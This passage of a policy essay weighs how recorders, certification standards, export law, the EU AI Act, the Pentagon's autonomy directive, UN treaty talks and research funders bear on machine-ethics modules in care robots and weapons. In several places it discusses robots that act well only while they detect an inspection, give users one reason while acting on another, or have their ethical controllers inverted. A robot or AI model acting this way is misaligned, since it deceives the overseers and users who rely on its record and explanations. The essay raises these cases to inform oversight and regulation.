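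The robot with the swapped buttons would pass that test, so the auditor must also find out what happened to the people. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one decision in 1,000 breaks the rules, an auditor would also need about 3,000 independent decisions with no breaches. A fleet of driverless cars could supply that many quickly, but an armed drone might not.

Recordings of a robot in ordinary use are better evidence of how it behaves than a demonstration, because a robot could detect an inspection and behave well only while it lasts. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and ran cleanly during it, and researchers discovered the higher emissions by measuring them on the road.

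But a manufacturer that builds the recorder can also make it record a false internal state. An independent body should therefore supply the recorder, or the recorder should also keep raw sensor data that an investigator can compare with the recorded state. Access is another problem, since Charisi and colleagues expect some manufacturers to regard the details of how their robots reason as proprietary. A court can overrule a care-robot company on this, but overruling an army will be harder.

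With those protections, a recorder is a good tool against legitimation, and it would expose some inverted controllers after the fact. It could also catch a robot that gives its user one reason while acting on another, if the recorder stores both. These uses are hard to extend to a large language model, because its recorded activations come without a readable rule to check them against.

### What a certificate would certify

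In certification, an independent body checks a product against a standard before sale. Charisi and colleagues suggest writing the ethical requirements as formal rules, as a set of test scenarios, or as statistical limits on behaviour over many cases. Formal rules suit mathematical proof, but the proof covers a learned component only if someone can first express in symbols what it has learned. Charisi and colleagues would let the regulator, manufacturer or user decide how much confidence is enough, provided that whoever decides can see how thorough the checking was.

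In 2017 they remarked that the standards for certifying a machine's ethics did not yet exist. Some related standards do now, but they mostly concern how a company designs a machine and what it discloses:

- BS 8611, a British guide from 2016 that its publisher revised in 2023, helps designers identify and reduce ethical harms from robots. According to Charisi and colleagues, the 2016 edition maps out the issues but doesn't prescribe the ethical requirements.
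- IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, sets out a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value and turning this into design requirements.
- IEEE 7001, also from 2021, defines levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators.

IEEE 7001 is the most useful of these against legitimation, because a hospital could require a particular level of transparency in its contract. For users, the higher levels require the machine to explain its latest action on request. This helps against persuasion only if the explanation accurately reflects why the machine acted, and someone still has to test that.

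None of the three standards specifies whether a care robot should respect a patient's refusal of medicine. They are also voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. Winfield hoped in 2018 that compliance would help manufacturers behave ethically, and it probably does help well-meaning ones. A less scrupulous manufacturer could follow a standard's process, reach a bad decision and still advertise that it used the standard. Laws against deceptive advertising can apply to false claims made to consumers, but the claim "designed using BS 8611" might be true.

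### Why export control usually misses a paper

Export control laws require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items and some military ones, while the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover most weapons.

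Both sets of American rules largely exempt open science. The Commerce rules don't control technology or most software once it is published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. They also exempt fundamental research, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and have not agreed to keep secret for proprietary or national security reasons. The arms rules have similar exemptions but define fundamental research more narrowly.

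The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research. It defines basic research more narrowly than the Commerce Department does, excluding work aimed primarily at a specific practical goal. A controller for a care robot has such a goal, so its developers would rely on the public-domain exemption, which covers them only after they publish. Before then, a European team might need a licence to email its code to a colleague on another continent, but only if the technology were on the control list or the team had reason to expect a forbidden use. Most machine ethics code meets neither condition.

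A university can publish a paper on Arkin's ethical governor that explains how to write the laws of war as logical constraints and how to search for a less destructive way to attack. An engineer in any country can read it, and nobody needs a licence. But a company might build a governor for one model of armed drone, with software that reads the drone's sensors, stores the blast radius of its missiles and controls whether they fire. That software may well count as part of a weapon, so the company would need a licence to sell it to a foreign army, and probably also to help that army install it. The idea is the same in both cases, but the company has tailored it to a weapon and hasn't made it public.

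University researchers can be prosecuted under export law. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison after an American jury convicted him of export offences in 2008. He had given Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from an Air Force drone project, which was restricted and so wasn't ordinary open research.

The exemptions also favour full release over restricted release. An author who limits access to model weights out of caution can't call them published, and so loses the exemption. This rarely matters for a care robot's model, but it could for one that finds people for armed drones.

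Export control can slow inversion that requires a finished military component, but it doesn't apply to inversion that someone can program from a paper or carry out within their own country. It has little effect on persuasion. It could even encourage legitimation, because EU governments must consider the risk of human rights abuses and violations of the laws of war when they license arms exports, and an exporter could cite its ethics module as a reason to approve the sale. Licensing officials should ask for the module's test results and find out who can override it.

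### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their use and level of risk. It doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover an ethical governor in a European army's drone. Because the exclusion depends on use, the Act could apply if the police later used the same drone for ordinary law enforcement.

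The EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, except for trials in real-world conditions. Publishing an inverted controller in a journal therefore doesn't breach the Act.

The EU's AI Act might prohibit selling a robot that misuses machine ethics research. The Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion robot that learned which frightened customers would hand over their savings would be an obvious target. In civilian life, these bans apply both to robots whose ethics modules have been inverted to cause harm and to robots that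 use them to manipulate people, and nobody has to prove that the ethics module was responsible.

The Act's rules are much weaker against explanations that are true but selective, as when the care robot mentions a patient's risk of falling but not the staff shortage. A regulator would struggle to show deceptive technique and significant harm. The Act contains no general offence of overstating what an ethics module can do. It also excludes weapons, the systems for which legitimation matters most.

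### The American rules on autonomous weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons rests mainly on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

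*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and protection against tampering, and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks, so it mainly addresses accidental failure, though the tampering provisions also help against inversion by outsiders. It binds only the Department of Defense and its component organisations, so foreign buyers do not have to follow it.

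The directive is less strict than many people think. Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that doesn't exist. A year later, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Horowitz's reading is better supported, since the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention. Policy rather than software provides the legitimacy here, because the public hears of a restraint that the text doesn't contain.

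On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum calls for the update to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

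The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 90-day period ended on 3 September, and by early December there was no public report of a new version. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, since it approved a new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them, which gives vendors an obvious opportunity to sell ethics modules.

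Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. In June 2026, a Senate committee approved a defence bill with provisions that stress human judgement and responsibility, though committee approval doesn't make it law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the bill also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

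Testing and senior review are the directive's most valuable safeguards against legitimation, because they require evidence that the whole weapon works. If the update shortened them, reassurance could depend more on an ethics module, with less evidence to support it. Persuasion is harder to control, because an operator who approves whatever the module recommends is formally exercising human judgement, and no definition of autonomy can establish whether they thought about the recommendation.

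### The UN talks

A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind armies that have no directive of their own. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a final report by consensus, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report lists elements for a possible instrument but leaves open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

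Campaigners saw the convention's review conference in November as the chance to turn those elements into law. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

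UN talks on killer robots ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment that it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention under which the talks were held has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block an agreement.

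Existing humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever software they use. An attack on civilians by a weapon whose ethical rules have been inverted would break this law, but enforcement usually comes only afterwards, and only if somebody can establish what happened.

A new treaty's effect on legitimation would depend on its wording. The Stop Killer Robots coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Under the ban on targeting people, such a weapon would be illegal however good its ethics module was. Umbrello and colleagues would object that this also rules out a weapon that might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A treaty that only required weapons to comply with humanitarian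 law would instead give manufacturers a reason to present their ethics modules as proof of compliance.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to cover software that persuades a human operator to fire. Prompt Media cites as examples Lavender and The Gospel, systems that the Israeli army reportedly used to help identify targets in Gaza. These systems support human decisions and are not necessarily autonomous weapons, but their operators may come to approve recommendations automatically. CSIS proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system itself. Rules written that way would be more likely to cover such software.

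### What funders can require

Funders have the most influence before publication, since afterwards they can usually do little except refuse the next grant. The EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, requires the work it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications. Applicants must also consider whether others could misuse their results.

The civil-use requirement controls what the grant holder does, so it hardly affects inversion by readers. A team can study care robots, comply with every condition and publish a paper that a weapons maker can read. The programme requires open access to peer-reviewed publications, although it allows researchers to keep data closed for good reasons. The requirement does stop the team from using the grant to build a military ethics module, which removes one possible source of legitimation.

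The European Commission has moved to relax this separation between civil and military research. In April 2025 it proposed opening part of Horizon Europe's support for start-ups to dual-use and defence technology, and in July it proposed allowing dual-use work in the next programme, planned for 2028 to 2034. Supporters argue that the separation wastes useful results. Relaxing it would barely change what a misuser can read, but a project could then present the same ethics module to hospitals and armies from the start, with the EU's name on both versions.

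The EU pays for military research through the European Defence Fund. Except for some defensive work, the fund can't support lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over decisions to strike people. This rule goes further than the UN conference did, but it restricts only EU funding, so a national government can still finance the same weapon.

Funders could do more about legitimation at little cost. When they fund an ethics module, they could pay a second team to try to corrupt it, and withhold the last instalment of the grant until both teams had published their findings. They could also require a plain statement of which conditions were untested. If the module explains its decisions to operators, the second team should test whether the explanations make people approve harmful actions. A manufacturer could still quote the favourable result, but anyone who looked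 up the project would also find the unfavourable one.
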